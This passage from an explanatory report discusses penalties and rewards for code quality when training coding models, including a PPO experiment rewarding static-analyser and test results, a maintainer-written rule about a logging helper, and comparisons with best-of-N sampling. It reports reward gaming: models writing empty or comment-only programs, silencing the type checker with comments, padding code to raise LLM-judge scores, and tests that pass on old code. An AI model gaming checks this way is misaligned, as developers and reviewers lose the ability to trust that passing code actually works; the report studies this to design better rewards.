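| How the code may change later | A second copy of the tax rate | Someone who knows the project | Review, or a criterion written by a maintainer |

Penalties are most reliable for rules that apply to all code, but they are least necessary there because a formatter or linter can quickly fix many violations.

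A general penalty could do harm when style rules differ between projects. A model that has learned never to indent with tabs would do worse in a project that requires them. The developer would have to include each project's rules in the training prompts and penalise only violations of them. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another benchmark, separates conventions for a whole codebase, such as its test framework, from local ones, such as reusing helper functions. It records violations of both when it assesses a model's tests, but they don't affect the final score.

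Lu and colleagues describe a fault that takes an experienced maintainer to notice. The task was to create a helper, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the helper and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed the helper to write to a file, each long warning would be split between the file and the error output.

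The maintainer made this a blocker. Once written down, the objection became a rule that a model could check, which supports Cheng's view that people can often point to what is wrong. But the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, and a rule about `LOG_WARNING` is of little use in other projects.

Some design faults become visible only over many changes. In one benchmark that Kadam reviews, models repeatedly extended their own programs, and the code's structure deteriorated in 77% of runs. Telling the models to write good code improved the initial code but didn't slow the deterioration. A penalty based on one change at a time could miss this kind of fault.

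### Training on the findings of static analysers

The clearest training experiment is by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with PPO, using the reward

α · q + (1 − α) · t

where q is 1 if an analyser finds no faults and 0 otherwise, t is the share of tests passed, and α sets the balance. Code that didn't run got −1. For general programming problems, the analyser was MyPy, which finds missing type annotations and mismatched types in Python. For database queries, it looked for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a query.

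The table shows the percentage of programs from the 7-billion-parameter model that met each standard.

| Reward | General: passes tests | General: no faults found | General: both | Database: passes tests | Database: no faults found | Database: both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 |
| Tests only | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
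| Analyser only | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 | 63.5 | 100 | 63.5 |
| Tests and analyser | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 | 85.9 | 100 | 85.9 |

Rewarding only test results made the model's database code much less safe, reducing the share with no detected flaws from 88.2% to 5.9%. This is strong evidence that rewarding one quality can create faults that the reward doesn't measure. Adding the analyser prevented this with almost no loss of correctness.

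Training on the analyser's feedback alone worked poorly, especially for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters). On the general problems, 99.8% of its programs had no detected faults, but only 4.4% passed the tests, down from 19.7% before training. In an earlier experiment that rewarded only the absence of faults, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments, which, like a refusal to answer, break none of the rules.

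The same analysers provided the rewards and measured the results, so the gains may partly reflect their particular rules. MyPy counts a missing type annotation as a fault, and much of the improvement on general problems may come from added annotations. PPO also reinforces programs that do better than expected, so the experiment doesn't show what penalties achieve alone.

A model can game a weighted sum. With α at 0.5, a program that runs but does nothing useful can earn 0.5 for having no faults, the same as a program that passes every test but lacks one annotation. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends making rewards for secondary qualities depend on correctness where possible. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) sets a weaker condition, applying its linter reward only to code that parses. An empty program also parses, so requiring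 code to pass tests would be safer.

A model could also learn to silence MyPy on any line by adding a short comment, as programmers can, unless the developer removes such comments before checking. If a language model scores the code, padding the code may raise its score. Kadam cites a study in which all the judges changed their scores after superficial edits such as added comments or renamed variables. Needless defensive checks, like the one in the redundant version of `basket_total`, usually pass both tests and linters, so neither discourages them.

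Maintainers' merge decisions could also serve as a training signal. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' attempts to make software faster. Smaller changes that removed code were more likely to be merged than large additions, but including a test had no detectable link to getting merged. Most of the merged tests also passed on the old code, so they didn't verify the improvement. A model trained on these decisions might learn to keep its changes small without learning to test them. FrontierCode guards against empty tests by running a model's tests on the original code, where they should fail.

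### Penalties compared with choosing the cleanest sample

A developer can also use an analyser's findings to help rank the candidates in best-of-N sampling, which doesn't require training the model. Kadam compared this approach with other techniques at equal computing budgets. The ranking matched or beat prompting, planning and self-correction in nearly all comparisons on measures it didn't use. Training-based techniques clearly beat it only on the number of issues their own analysers counted.

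Asking a model to revise its code until it passed the analyser had the same limitation. This reduced the number of issues, but a language model rated the resulting code worse for every model tested. The revisions also lowered accuracy on one older set of problems by up to 9.94 points. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, no technique clearly changed correctness, so that loss may be specific to the older problems.

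Kadam then tested 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Only one clearly beat best-of-N sampling on the quality it was meant to improve, and that result could easily be chance. Another 22 did clearly worse. Training might still be worthwhile for a heavily used model, because best-of-N sampling requires generating extra programs for every request. With two Gemma models, choosing from more programs also made the selected program less likely to pass hidden tests.
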